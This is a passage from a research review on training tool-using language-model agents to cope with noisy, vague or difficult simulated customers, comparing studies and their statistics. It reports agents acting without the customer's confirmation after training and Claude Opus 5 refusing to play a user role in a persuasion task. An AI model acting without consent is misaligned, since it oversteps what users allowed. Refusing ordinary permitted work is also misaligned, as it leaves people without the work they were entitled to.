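Because the third step does the calculation separately for clean and noisy attempts, the agent learns most from whichever outcome is rarer in each group. Suppose three of four clean attempts succeed but only one of four noisy ones does. If all eight were pooled, every success would get +1 and every failure −1. With separate groups, the noisy success gets +1.73 and each noisy failure −0.58, while each clean success gets +0.58 and the clean failure −1.73.

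An agent that fails at almost every task can also satisfy the rule in the fourth step, because the gap between its success rates on clean and noisy tasks is small. Qwen3-8B already did so before training, when it succeeded on 1.75% of clean travel tasks and 0.75% of noisy ones.

NoisyAgent and the main baseline, which uses no noise, both train the same model with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits updates based on whole responses instead of single words. The table shows average success rates in per cent for Qwen3-8B. The noisy tests come from AgentNoiseBench and combine user noise with tool noise.

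| Tasks | Noisy test: untrained | Clean training | NoisyAgent | Clean test: untrained | Clean training | NoisyAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 24.12 | 31.80 | 36.40 | 35.31 | 46.49 | 47.59 |
| Airline | 23.00 | 32.50 | 38.00 | 27.00 | 37.50 | 40.00 |
| Telephone support | 21.05 | 34.43 | 38.38 | 22.59 | 39.04 | 40.79 |
| Delivery | 11.75 | 16.00 | 21.50 | 13.75 | 21.25 | 22.25 |
| In-store | 8.50 | 15.00 | 16.25 | 15.50 | 23.00 | 24.00 |
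| Travel | 0.75 | 2.75 | 4.75 | 1.75 | 4.50 | 5.00 |

Compared with clean training, NoisyAgent raised success by an average of 3.8 points in the noisy tests and 1.3 points in the clean ones, so about a third of the gain in the noisy tests looks like general improvement. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the average gains were 4.7 points in the noisy tests and 1.8 in the clean ones.

Much of the improvement on the noisy retail tasks came from training without noise, which raised success by nearly 8 points. Adding noise to the training raised it by another 4.6 points.

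Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the method and tested Qwen3-8B on the delivery tasks.

| Version | Noisy test, % | Clean test, % |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50 | 22.25 |
| Fixed difficulty instead of a schedule | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| No noise in training | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| No training | 11.75 | 13.75 |

Putting noise in every attempt removed nearly all the benefit of training, even on clean tasks. The schedule mattered much less. The 1.5-point difference is 6 of the 400 test attempts, which could easily be due to chance.

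### Did the agents learn to handle users or tools?

The main gain doesn't show transfer, because the test contains the noises used in training. AgentNoiseBench, which shares several authors with NoisyAgent, includes ambiguous, inconsistent and redundant user messages, and its tool noises also closely match those used in training. Topic drift is the clearest exception, so a separate score for it would have provided a small test of transfer. However, Chen and colleagues don't report results by type of noise, and they didn't train agents on user noise alone or tool noise alone.

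Most of the gain may therefore have come from tool noise. On τ²-Bench, tool noise harmed the models that Wang and colleagues tested about three times as much as user noise did, so there was more performance to recover. The published case study also concerns tools. A customer wants to return a keyboard and a mouse, and the shop's system intermittently reports too many requests. The untrained agent collects everything it needs but then starts recommending desk lamps and never processes the return, while NoisyAgent does. Of 23 retail tasks that only NoisyAgent solved, 78% were similar, in that the untrained agent understood the request but did not act on it. This improvement is useful, but it has little to do with working out what an unclear customer wants.

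A third study, *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026), lets us roughly separate the two kinds of noise. It also trained Qwen3-8B, starting with supervised training on 54,000 conversations. In some of these, a simulated user corrected the agent, occasionally with vague or wrong advice. In the reinforcement learning that followed, a quarter of the attempts contained tool failures and none contained added user noise. The table compares the result with EnvScaler, an earlier method that trained the same model in clean environments and supplied the tasks for Agent-Reflex's reinforcement learning.

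| Test | EnvScaler, % | Agent-Reflex, % | Relative gain, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, clean | 37.9 | 62.1 | 64 |
| τ²-Bench, user noise | 33.4 | 53.4 | 60 |
| τ²-Bench, tool noise | 20.8 | 38.4 | 85 |
| VitaBench, clean | 15.8 | 17.5 | 11 |
| VitaBench, user noise | 13.6 | 15.2 | 12 |
| VitaBench, tool noise | 5.0 | 9.4 | 88 |

On both benchmarks, success with user noise rose in almost the same proportion as clean success. General improvement could therefore explain all of that rise, although Dong and colleagues describe the noisy scores as generalisation to unseen disturbances. Only success with tool noise rose by a clearly larger proportion than clean success. Training mainly on tool failures seems to have made the agent better overall and at handling tool failures, but no more robust to difficult users in particular. The comparison is loose because Agent-Reflex had more training than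 EnvScaler, and of a different kind.

When Dong and colleagues also removed the user corrections from the supervised data, the average score over both kinds of noise fell from 45.9 to 43.0 on τ²-Bench and from 12.3 to 10.9 on VitaBench. They do not report the effect on user noise alone. Agent-Reflex scored higher than EnvScaler and the untrained model on all 13 types of noise, but they do not subtract the lead it already had without noise.

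### Hiding sentences from the agent

Bao and colleagues isolated one kind of user noise, missing sentences. A cooperative simulated user answers normally, then a program replaces each sentence of the reply with an "inaudible" marker with a probability of 20% or 40%. The opening message always arrives complete. If the flight customer answers "I want to leave on Friday 12 June. Please charge my Visa", the agent might see only the marker and the sentence about the card. The customer doesn't know that anything is missing.

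This keeps the user's goal, knowledge and manner the same, whereas telling a simulator to be vague can change all three. To the agent, the result looks like underspecification, except that the marker shows where something is missing.

The team trained two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-2B, with GRPO on τ²-Bench's retail tasks and on ToolWOZ, a set of restaurant, hotel, train and attraction bookings. Some agents trained with clear users and others with a fixed rate of masking. A "hybrid" rotated between no masking, 20% and 40%, and a "curriculum" raised the rate gradually from 0 to 40%. The team then tested every agent with every kind of user, giving the train-by-test comparison needed to measure a gain properly. The table gives the 4B model's success rates in per cent.

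| Users in training | τ²-Bench: clear | 20% masked | 40% masked | ToolWOZ: clear | 20% masked | 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7 | 40.5 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 72.6 | 69.0 |
| Clear | 53.9 | 51.0 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 80.5 | 74.6 |
| 20% masked | 45.1 | 39.2 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 82.4 | 77.1 |
| 40% masked | 47.1 | 42.2 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 80.5 | 74.8 |
| Hybrid | 51.0 | 44.1 | 43.1 | 86.1 | 82.7 | 77.8 |
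| Curriculum | 52.9 | 44.1 | 42.2 | 86.5 | 80.1 | 75.4 |

The agent trained with clear users scored about 13 points lower on τ²-Bench and 11 points lower on ToolWOZ when 40% of sentences were masked. Training with masked users did not reliably recover that loss. On τ²-Bench, the agent trained at 20% masking lost only 5 points at 40% masking, but this was because it scored lower with clear users to begin with. It did no better than the first agent with masked users.

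This model's largest gains at 40% masking were about 3 points on ToolWOZ. Bao and colleagues treat gains this small as noise, because three training runs of a single configuration for the 2B model ranged over 6 points. For the 2B model, the effect of masked training at 40% masking ranged from a 12-point loss to a 6-point gain. Across both models and both benchmarks, the 16 agents trained with some masking averaged 0.3 points below the matching agents trained with clear users.

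No single comparison in this study could rule out a gain as large as NoisyAgent's. The τ²-Bench scores come from 34 tasks, each tried three times, and some scores varied by 10 points between rounds of testing. The average over all 16 agents is better evidence that masked training did not consistently help.

### Why more questions did not help

Because the customer still knows the hidden details, the agent can ask for them. Bao and colleagues added a warning to the prompt that replies might be incomplete, and an instruction to ask the customer to repeat them before using a tool. On ToolWOZ, agents then asked five times as often after a masked reply. But at 40% masking, success rose by 1.9 points for the untrained model and fell by 1.2 points for the one trained with clear users.

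To measure how much asking a question helped, the team copied 150 conversations at points where masking seemed to have hidden a needed detail, then continued each in several ways. Rewards were on a scale of 0 to 100.

| What happened next | Gain over continuing normally, points |
|---|---|
| The hidden reply was restored | 11.0 |
| The agent asked once for a repeat | 4.5 |
| The agent asked whenever anything was masked | 1.3 |
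| The agent learned which booking details were missing | 1.5 |

Asking one question recovered 41% as much as restoring the reply did. An audit later found that 39 of the 150 conversations hadn't lost a required booking detail and that six others had partly wrong labels. In the remaining 105, asking one question recovered only 25% as much. Masking probably causes part of the shortfall, since it can also hide the customer's answer. At a masking rate of 40%, a sentence that the customer repeats has a 60% chance of reaching the agent. Each question also uses one of the agent's 16 turns.

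The agents were poor at recognising which details they lacked. When asked to list the missing booking details, the 4B agents named 62% to 65% of those that were missing, but also 53% to 58% of those they had already received. An agent that makes this mistake will waste many of its questions on details it already has. OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b named 75% of the missing details and 2% of those it had received. The audit's findings apply to these figures too, but a difference that large is unlikely to come from the labels alone.

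Bao and colleagues estimate that lost identifiers, such as order numbers, accounted for only about 1 of the 13 points lost to masking on τ²-Bench. When masking hid an identifier, the agent asked about it 76% of the time, and 94% of these gaps were eventually filled.

Training with clear users also made the 4B agent more likely to act without the customer's confirmation, which the success rate doesn't measure. When the customer's "yes" to a proposed action was masked, the untrained agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training with clear users, it went ahead 78% of the time. The reward checks only the final database, and a clear customer nearly always confirms, so waiting for an answer rarely affected the reward.

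The team tried rewarding the desired behaviour directly. A bonus for asking for missing information or recovering a hidden detail changed neither behaviour nor success. It gave a different signal from the ordinary reward in only 2% to 7% of groups. A reward for keeping an accurate record of the conversation was unrelated to whether the booking succeeded, and it made training worse.

### STAGPO: comparing turns in the same situation

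Bao and colleagues then used that record for a different purpose in their method, state-grouped policy optimization (STAGPO). Before every action, the agent writes a note that the user doesn't see. The note lists what the task needs, what is still missing, and how the agent is trying to fill the gap, including its last three tool calls and their results.

The method reduces each note to a short key. For ToolWOZ, this consists of the kind of booking, the next action, which details are known (but not their values), and the outcome of the last tool call. Turns with the same key form a group if they come from at least three of the eight attempts at a task. Each turn in the group receives extra credit:

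step credit = (G − average G of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards for the task,

where G is the attempt's final reward multiplied by 0.95 for every turn still to come. STAGPO adds the step credit to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

Suppose four of the eight attempts at the Denver booking succeed, and in three of the eight the agent at some point has found flights but doesn't know the date.

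| Next action | Outcome | G | Step credit | GRPO advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the date | Succeeds 2 turns later | 0.90 | +0.71 | +1 | +1.71 |
| Asks for the date | Succeeds 6 turns later | 0.74 | +0.38 | +1 | +1.38 |
| Books without a date | Fails | 0 | −1.09 | −1 | −2.09 |

All three turns started from the same difficulty, so the comparison reflects the agent's choice more than whether it happened to lose the date. The notes don't have to be accurate, because if the agent makes the same mistake in all three, the turns still end up in the same group.

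Before this stage, the model trains on 33 of its own successful conversations, a step called a cold start. Without it, different attempts seldom produce matching notes, and the 2B model did worse on ToolWOZ at 40% masking with STAGPO than with GRPO (67.1% against 72.0%). Adding notes alone didn't help. After the same cold start, GRPO scored 62.5% without notes and 60.1% with them, while STAGPO scored 76.8%.

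Training on masked users does seem to have helped with STAGPO. The next table shows the success rate (%) on ToolWOZ at 40% masking for agents trained with clear users or at 40% masking. It includes InfoPO and UserRL, another method for training with simulated users.

| Method | 2B: trained with clear users | 2B: trained with masked users | 4B: trained with clear users | 4B: trained with masked users |
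|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO after the cold start | 67.1 | 62.5 | 80.6 | 77.2 |
| UserRL | 66.4 | 57.9 | 70.3 | 59.1 |
| InfoPO | 74.8 | 74.0 | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| STAGPO | 72.9 | 76.8 | 80.8 | 81.5 |

Training with masked users raised STAGPO's score by 3.9 points for the 2B model and 0.7 for the 4B model, but it lowered or barely changed the scores of the other methods. The 2B gain is fairly credible because all three STAGPO runs with masked users beat both runs with clear users. The 4B results come from single runs.

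The paper's larger figures compare STAGPO with GRPO, and they depend on where GRPO started. For the 4B model on ToolWOZ, STAGPO's reported lead is 2.6 points with clear users, 4.7 with 20% masking and 6.7 with 40% masking, when both methods are trained and tested under the same condition. Against GRPO from the same cold start, these leads shrink to 0.2, 0.1 and 4.3 points. On τ²-Bench, the 2B model's lead at 40% masking shrinks from 16.6 points to 1.0. But the cold start made GRPO worse for the 2B model on ToolWOZ, so the reported lead of 4.8 points is the more cautious figure there.

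STAGPO's gains also carried over to other levels of masking. After training at 40% masking, the 2B model scored 84.1% on ToolWOZ with clear users, compared with 78.7% for GRPO and 82.3% for STAGPO trained with clear users. At 20% masking, a rate not used in its training, it scored 81.5%, compared with 74.3% for GRPO and 74.8% for STAGPO trained at 20%. The pattern was weaker on τ²-Bench, where InfoPO or the hybrid scored higher than STAGPO at 20% masking.

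These results show transfer to milder noise and to no noise, but not to another type of noise. Bao and colleagues did not test users who are vague, inconsistent or mistaken. They acknowledge that people don't mark the information they leave out. Unmarked omissions are harder to notice, and STAGPO's agents always had a marker to react to. Bao and colleagues also designed the keys by hand for each set of tasks, around the details a booking or a return needs. A key that records only whether the date is known would be the same whether the customer gave one date or two conflicting ones.

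### Why the two studies disagree

Differences in training schedules explain some of the disagreement. Bao and colleagues' fixed rates applied masking to every attempt, and Chen and colleagues also found that adding noise to every attempt worked badly. The curriculum ended the same way because it raised the rate on a timetable, regardless of how well the agent was doing. The hybrid is the closest to NoisyAgent's mixture. With the 4B model at 40% masking, it beat training with clear users by 1.9 points on τ²-Bench and 3.2 on ToolWOZ, not far below NoisyAgent's average gain of 3.8. But with the 2B model, it made no difference on τ²-Bench and lowered the ToolWOZ score by 12 points.

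Bao and colleagues emphasise the kind of noise. Masking removes information that the agent needs, whereas irrelevant remarks leave the request intact. This difference may well matter, but it isn't complete, because NoisyAgent's ambiguous users also leave things out and the masked customer will usually repeat a detail if asked. Tool noise seems at least as important. Only NoisyAgent was trained and tested on failed tool calls, and an agent can learn a simple and reliable response to them, which is to try again. Training one agent on user noise and another on tool noise, then testing both on each, would show how much of the gain comes from training on user noise.

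Model size could also matter. The agents that didn't benefit had 2 or 4 billion parameters, while those that did had 8 or 32 billion. Larger models may be better at working out what is missing, as gpt-oss-120b was. Meituan, the Chinese delivery company where several of the NoisyAgent researchers work, used a similar noise schedule on a 560-billion-parameter model. Its *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) says noisy training raised success from 13.3% to 20.5% on a noisy version of VitaBench and from 62.2% to 67.1% on a noisy τ²-Bench. Scores on the clean versions rose by about 1 point. These tests also mixed user and tool noise. Another difference is that Bao and colleagues switched off their models' step-by-step thinking, while NoisyAgent's models wrote thousands of words of reasoning per task.

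There is some evidence that NoisyAgent's gain isn't due to chance. Chen and colleagues trained three clean baselines for each model, using GRPO, GSPO and another variant called DAPO. Averaged over the six noisy sets of tasks, these baselines scored within 1.2 points of one another for the 8B model and within 0.5 for the 32B model. NoisyAgent beat the best of them by 3.8 and 4.7 points. A lucky training run is still possible, because Chen and colleagues repeated each test four times but don't report repeating the training. Run-to-run variation is a bigger problem for the smaller models. GRPO with masked users gave the 2B model 62.1% on ToolWOZ in Bao and colleagues' first experiment and an average of 72.0% in a later one, which used somewhat different settings and a different way of choosing the final version.

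It is also unclear where the training tasks came from. Chen and colleagues describe newly generated tasks in their main text, but state in their appendix that the tasks came from τ²-Bench and VitaBench. Dong and colleagues also describe the results as coming from training on the tested domains. If the tasks did come from these benchmarks, the agents may have practised on some of the test tasks. The clean baselines would have had the same advantage, so this wouldn't explain NoisyAgent's lead over them, but the lead might be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

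How each method assigns credit probably matters too. NoisyAgent compares noisy attempts only with other noisy attempts, and STAGPO compares turns only with others in the same situation, so the agent is less likely to be penalized for having a difficult user. Plain GRPO lacks this protection when some attempts lose more information than others. Separate groups can't be essential, though, because Dong and colleagues pooled clean and noisy attempts and their agent still improved. Their method had another source of detailed feedback: it used written lessons from past failures to score the agent's individual choices during training.

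## Do agents trained with some difficult users cope with others?

Neither of the main studies of noisy training tested an agent on a kind of difficult user that was missing from its training. Three other projects come closer, because they score agents separately with several kinds of user or test them with users not included in training.

### Four ways of being difficult

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, September 2025) draws four difficult user behaviours from marketing research and from logs of people talking to chatbots. It starts with a cooperative simulator like the one in τ-bench and adds a module that tracks which details the user has given. Every scored conversation therefore contains everything the agent needs, however awkwardly the user delivers it.

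They tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, two Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 70B, running each task four times. The tasks were 157 from τ-bench and 89 sets of bookings from MultiWOZ, which covers restaurants, hotels, trains and taxis. The table shows the five models' average success rate as a percentage.

| User | What the simulator does | MultiWOZ | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | States each wish clearly | 61.0 | 29.7 |
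| Unavailable requests | Adds three wishes that the agent's tools cannot meet, such as a window seat on a train | 54.1 | 26.7 |
| Digression | Adds unrelated remarks and questions, and complains if the agent ignores them | 46.6 | 22.7 |
| Impatience | Becomes angry after refusals or delays, and stays that way | 55.1 | 26.8 |
| Incomplete messages | Writes fragments such as "Book train, 2" or breaks off in mid-sentence | 49.5 | 27.8 |

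Unavailable requests are a form of false premise, since the user asks for something impossible. Digressions add irrelevant material, and incomplete messages combine surface errors with underspecification. Impatience barely counts as noise, because an angry user may still say clearly what they want.

Digression lowered success the most, by an average of 29.1% relative to cooperative users. Incomplete messages lowered it by about 18%, unavailable requests by about 12% and impatience by about 11%. Some of the fall from digression comes from the simulator's complaints, which use up the 30 steps an agent has for each task. GPT-4.1-nano, which drew the most complaints, ran out of steps in 44% of its MultiWOZ conversations with digressing users, compared with 15% with cooperative ones. Raising the limit to 50 steps for the two weakest models closed only about a third of the gap between digressing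 and cooperative users.

The results may understate how much impatient customers affect agents. Shim and colleagues stopped agents from transferring customers to a human, because agents did so too often. In an earlier trial of 240 conversations, GPT-4.1-mini transferred 17 cooperative customers and 87 impatient ones. Agents that could still transfer customers would probably have failed more often with impatient ones.

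Two behaviours together lowered scores more than either alone. The team tested GPT-4.1-mini with all six pairs of behaviours on both benchmarks, and in 10 of the 12 cases the drop was larger than the two separate drops combined. On τ-bench, impatience alone lowered the score by 0.4 points and incomplete messages alone by 0.1, but the two together lowered it by 7.4.

### What carries over from clean training?

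Shim and colleagues then trained small models to imitate successful MultiWOZ conversations between GPT-4.1-mini and the simulated users. For Qwen2.5-3B they prepared three training sets, each with 1,308 conversations:

- **Clean:** only cooperative users.
- **Equal mixture:** 40% cooperative users and 15% for each difficult behaviour.
- **Weighted mixture:** 40% cooperative users, 30% incomplete messages, and 10% for each of the other three behaviours.

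| Training | Cooperative | Unavailable requests | Digression | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.6 | 61.2 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 73.0 |
| Equal mixture | 93.5 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 89.6 | 78.4 |
| Weighted mixture | 91.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 87.6 | 82.3 |

Clean training helped a lot with difficult users too. Before any training, the small models mostly completed fewer than 4% of tasks, whereas the clean-trained agent succeeded with 61% to 85% of difficult users. Much of what an agent needs to serve a difficult customer is the ability to use the booking tools.

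How well training on clean conversations carried over depended on the user's behaviour. Compared with cooperative users, the agent's success fell by about 7 points with impatient users, 9 with users who digressed, 19 with users who sent incomplete messages and 30 with users who asked for something unavailable. An impatient customer needs the same bookings as a polite one, so clean conversations teach nearly everything required. They give much less practice in telling a customer that something is impossible and moving on. When users made such requests, the agent reread its tools' documentation an average of 1.86 times per conversation, compared with 0.07 for cooperative users.

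The order was also different for untrained agents, which had the most trouble with digression, so which behaviour is hardest depends partly on the agent's training.

The equal mixture raised success by 24.5 points for unavailable requests and by 4 to 5 points for each of the other difficult behaviours. It also raised success with cooperative users by 2 points, although the agent had trained with 60% fewer of them. The training sets are the same size, so extra practice with the tools cannot explain these gains.

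The weighted mixture doubled the share of incomplete messages to try to improve the lowest score. Success with those messages rose by another 3.9 points, and three of the other scores fell by about 2. All of these changes could be due to chance, because each score rests on 356 conversations and the difference between two agents has a standard error of 2 to 3 points. Even if the losses are real, they may only reflect less practice. The weighted mixture contains a third fewer conversations with each of the other difficult behaviours, so the losses don't show that learning to handle incomplete messages makes an agent worse with impatient customers.

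### How to turn this into a test of transfer

Both mixtures include all four behaviours, so neither result shows how an agent would handle a behaviour missing from its training. A true test would need only small changes. To hold out unavailable requests, for example, a team could train an agent on 40% cooperative users and 20% for each of the other three behaviours, keeping the total at 1,308 conversations. The result would fall somewhere between the clean and equal-mixture scores, or outside them, and could be expressed as the share of the gap that the agent closes:

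share closed = (success with the held-out behaviour − 61.2) / (85.7 − 61.2).

An agent that scored 66% would close a fifth of the gap, suggesting that handling impossible requests is largely a separate skill. A score of 81% would close four-fifths, suggesting that agents learn most of that skill from practice with other difficult users.

Unavailable requests are the best behaviour to hold out because their gap is the widest. The gap for the other behaviours is only about 5 points, and measuring a fraction of that would take many more conversations. Reducing the standard error of a difference to 1 point would take about 2,500 conversations per agent.

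### Personas that evolve

The method in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (May 2026), called Persona Policies, uses a broader range of users. It searches for personas that resemble real customers:

1. A program takes a task and asks a language model for several personas, switching a list of behaviours on or off for each. The first version of the list contains terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity.
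2. The model expands each persona into instructions about how the simulated user should communicate. The user's goal stays the same.
3. The simulated users talk to an agent, and the method scores their conversations.
4. Another language model rewrites the program in the light of the scores, and the cycle repeats up to 70 times.

The score combines two measures. The first is a classifier's estimate of how likely each conversation is to involve a human, based on 19 features such as words per message and how often the user pushes back. The second measures how well the personas cover the range of real behaviour. It treats each conversation as a point defined by those features and calculates

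coverage = 1 − (a + b) / 2d,

with a minimum of zero. Here a is the average distance from each human conversation to the nearest simulated one, b is the average distance from each simulated conversation to the nearest human one, and d is the average distance between human conversations. A group of personas that are all angry in the same way would leave many human conversations far from any simulated one, so a would be large and coverage low.

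The search can replace the original behaviours. In one evolved program, users instead send their thoughts in fragments, give one detail at a time, type carelessly as if on a phone, answer only the last question, and let their stress show. These users combine surface errors with missing information.

### Testing with another team's users

The team fine-tuned Gemma 4 31B on successful conversations from τ²-Bench. One version trained only with the default simulator, and the other with both the default simulator and the evolved personas. Both versions had the same amount of data and number of training steps.

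The test users came from a different project, *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (2026), which provides sceptical, incoherent, impatient and confused customers. Separate agents were trained on shop tasks, on airline tasks, and on both. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Test user | Shop: clean | Shop: with personas | Airline: clean | Airline: with personas | Both: clean | Both: with personas |
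|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default simulator | 67.5 | 75.0 | 65 | 65 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| Sceptical | 15.0 | 17.5 | 40 | 40 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Incoherent | 22.5 | 22.5 | 30 | 30 | 38.3 | 45.0 |
| Impatient | 20.0 | 20.0 | 30 | 50 | 26.7 | 28.0 |
| Confused | 27.5 | 40.0 | 35 | 45 | 41.7 | 43.3 |

The paper highlights a gain of 12.5 points with confused shop customers. The scores are consistent with one attempt at each of 40 shop tasks, which would make this gain five tasks. The largest gain also varies by setting, appearing with confused users in the shop, impatient users in the airline, and incoherent users when the agent trains on both. If the personas had taught one particular skill, the largest gain should have appeared with the same kind of user each time.

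The overall gain is more consistent but small. In each of the three comparisons, training with personas added about six successful conversations with difficult users, out of 160 for the shop, 80 for the airline and 240 for both. (The paper reports an average of 40% with difficult users for the clean-trained airline agent, but its four scores average 34%, so the airline gain is larger than the printed averages suggest.) In the shop, success rose more with the default simulator than with difficult users on average, so general improvement could explain the shop result.

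### How new were the test users?

The paper describes the four test users as outside the training distribution. Another team wrote their instructions, but their behaviour overlaps heavily with that of the training users. Scepticism was on the original list, impatience is close to frustration, and incoherence and confusion both overlap with ambiguity. The paper also notes that the evolved personas often second-guess earlier turns, as the confused test users do.

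The search does not depend on that original list. When the team started again from politeness, openness, trust and patience, the evolved personas were just as human-like and covered slightly more of the range of real behaviour. This suggests that the difficult behaviours come from the human data, which is encouraging for realism. It also means that any behaviour common among real customers is likely to end up in the training, so a test that uses common behaviours is unlikely to show how agents handle ones they weren't trained on.

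Oddly, the agents improved least on scepticism, the test behaviour that most clearly matched the original list. With sceptical users, they completed one more task in the shop and showed no improvement elsewhere. Practice with a behaviour of the same name evidently does not guarantee a gain.

A related project gives weaker evidence of transfer. *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on about 6,300 conversations with simulated users who reveal their wishes gradually, correct the agent and sometimes introduce inconsistencies. This training raised scores on the team's own benchmark by 4.1% for Qwen3.5-27B and 15.7% for MiMo-V2-Flash. However, the benchmark's users also reveal information gradually and contradict themselves, so the models were tested largely on behaviour they had met in training. Some of the gains may also come from extra practice with tools.

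### Did the training help with live users?

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* also tested its agents with people. The 36 participants completed 239 chats covering 30 shop and airline tasks, without knowing which agent they were using.

| Measure | Clean training (116 chats) | With personas (123 chats) |
|---|---|---|
| Task success, % | 29.5 | 36.4 |
| Participant thought the task was complete, % | 56.0 | 62.6 |
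| Agent did something unwanted, % | 18.6 | 10.2 |
| Tool calls per chat | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

The paper's main reported gain of 23% is relative. The absolute gain is 6.9 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6 points, so that difference alone could easily be due to chance. The evidence looks stronger when results are compared within tasks, where the odds of success roughly double.

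The fall in unwanted actions is more suggestive, at nearly two standard errors. Together with the longer chats and fewer tool calls, it fits an agent that checks with the customer more often before acting. The drop in average tool calls is less reliable evidence, because the number of calls per chat varied far more for the clean-trained agent, and a few chats with very many calls may have inflated its average.

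A language model partly shaped the participants' behaviour. During the chat, it showed them cards with two suggestions, one cooperative and one resistant, such as doubting the agent or withholding a detail. Participants could ignore the cards and always wrote their own messages, but some of the difficulty was of a kind the personas had already introduced in training. The results also combine all participants, so they can't show whether the agent improved with confused customers, reluctant ones or both.

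### A simulator with thirteen difficult behaviours

In October 2026, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (*MIMESIS*) tested agents with a wider range of simulated users. Their simulator, also called MIMESIS, is a 9-billion-parameter model trained on human conversations, including some in which people reported what they were thinking. They also trained it to show 13 difficult behaviours, including contradicting itself, relying on false premises, refusing to answer clarifying questions, adding requirements late, and judging the agent by standards it never stated.

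The team then used MIMESIS to train an agent, Qwen3-8B, with GRPO. They trained a comparison agent the same way, but with GPT-5.5 as the user. Both agents trained in five environments, one of which was based on τ-bench. The team tested them in those five and three others, with the user played by nine models that had not been used in training.

The agent trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user averaged 26.10 across the nine test users, and the agent trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.54. The MIMESIS-trained agent scored higher with every test user, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. Without this training, the agent scored about 18.5, so most of the improvement came from training with a simulated user rather than from the choice of simulator.

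A further method, coached on-policy self-distillation (CSD), raised the mean to 31.09. After each of the agent's replies, the simulator produces a private thought as well as its next message. A coaching model reads both and writes a short note on how the reply could have been better. If the agent booked Friday without asking, for example, the note might tell it to check the date first. A copy of the agent then rereads the original reply with the note in view, and each word receives a weight:

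weight = σ(5 × [log P(word | conversation and note) − log P(word | conversation)]).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A word that becomes twice as likely with the note has a weight of 0.97, an unaffected word has 0.5, and a word that becomes half as likely has 0.03. Training then makes the heavily weighted words more probable, and also rewards the agent for completing the task, as usual. The agent does not have the notes when it talks to a user.

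### New noise or only new simulators?

The nine test users differ in which model plays them. Every difficult behaviour in the tests also appeared in training, so the results are evidence of transfer between simulators. STAGPO's gains at other levels of masking likewise show transfer between users with the same kind of noise.

Many of the test users were probably easy to serve. Five were general assistants such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. In a separate experiment on τ-bench, Phan and colleagues found that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded with 64% of real users but with 82% to 84% of users played by leading assistants. The other four test users were models built to simulate people. If MIMESIS had mainly taught the agent to handle difficult people, its advantage might be larger with those four. The advantage averaged 3.4 points in both groups, so a general improvement explains the results at least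 as well.

The scores for individual environments also suggest that the improvement is uneven. The table averages them over the test users. (The environments use different scales, and the overall means above are not simple averages of them.)

| Environment | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | MIMESIS and CSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 13.3 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| Turtle | 26.8 | 26.8 | 31.3 |
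| Function | 6.3 | 20.5 | 17.0 |
| τ-bench | 14.1 | 15.6 | 14.3 |
| Persuade (eight users) | 34.6 | 43.7 | 45.0 |
| Intention (held out) | 164.9 | 192.9 | 185.0 |
| Telepathy (held out) | 56.9 | 57.5 | 61.8 |
| Search (held out) | 46.2 | 49.4 | 51.5 |

(Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user in Persuade, so its zero scores are left out.)

Replacing GPT-5.5 with MIMESIS more than tripled the score in Function but changed the scores in Travel, Turtle and Telepathy by less than a point. In τ-bench, the environment most like the flight example, the score rose by 1.4 points, and the agent succeeded more often with five of the nine test users. CSD removed nearly all of that gain. The improvement in the three held-out environments is more encouraging because it shows that the agent did not just learn its training tasks. However, all these comparisons reuse the same few trained agents, so agreement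 across nine test users is weaker evidence than agreement across nine separate experiments.

The choice of training method mattered about as much as the choice of user. An agent trained with MIMESIS using InfoPO, which rewards questions whose answers affect the agent's next action, had a mean score of about 26.7. An agent trained with GPT-5.5 using ordinary GRPO scored almost the same.

It is also unclear whether the 13 difficult behaviours contributed to the agents' gains. Phan and colleagues trained a version of MIMESIS without those behaviours and found that it resembled real users less closely, but they did not train an agent with it. MIMESIS also differs from GPT-5.5 in many other ways, including its training on human conversations, and any of these could explain the agents' gains.

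Researchers could use the simulator for a much more direct test. When training the simulator, the team assigned it one behaviour at a time in customer-support scenarios. Researchers could use the same control to train an agent with users who show twelve of the behaviours, then test it with users who show the thirteenth. Holding out false premises would be especially informative, as long as the training also excluded the closely related behaviour of insisting on something the agent has already said is impossible.

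## Do results with simulated users hold for real ones?

Most of the agents described so far were trained and tested with language models playing the user. An agent that copes with simulated vagueness may not cope with vagueness from real people.

### Why simulated customers are easy to serve

The simulated user is usually an ordinary assistant model. Its hidden instructions contain the customer's goal and standing rules, such as revealing details only when the agent asks for them and inventing nothing. For the flight example, they would give the route, the date, the 8 a.m. departure and the Visa card in one tidy paragraph.

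A model playing the user can see that paragraph at every turn, whereas a person has to remember the date or look it up. Training also makes simulated users differ from real ones. Developers train assistants to be helpful, thorough and clear, and Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found that a prompt doesn't reliably override these habits. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the user role only 39% of the time. Otherwise it tried to answer its own question.

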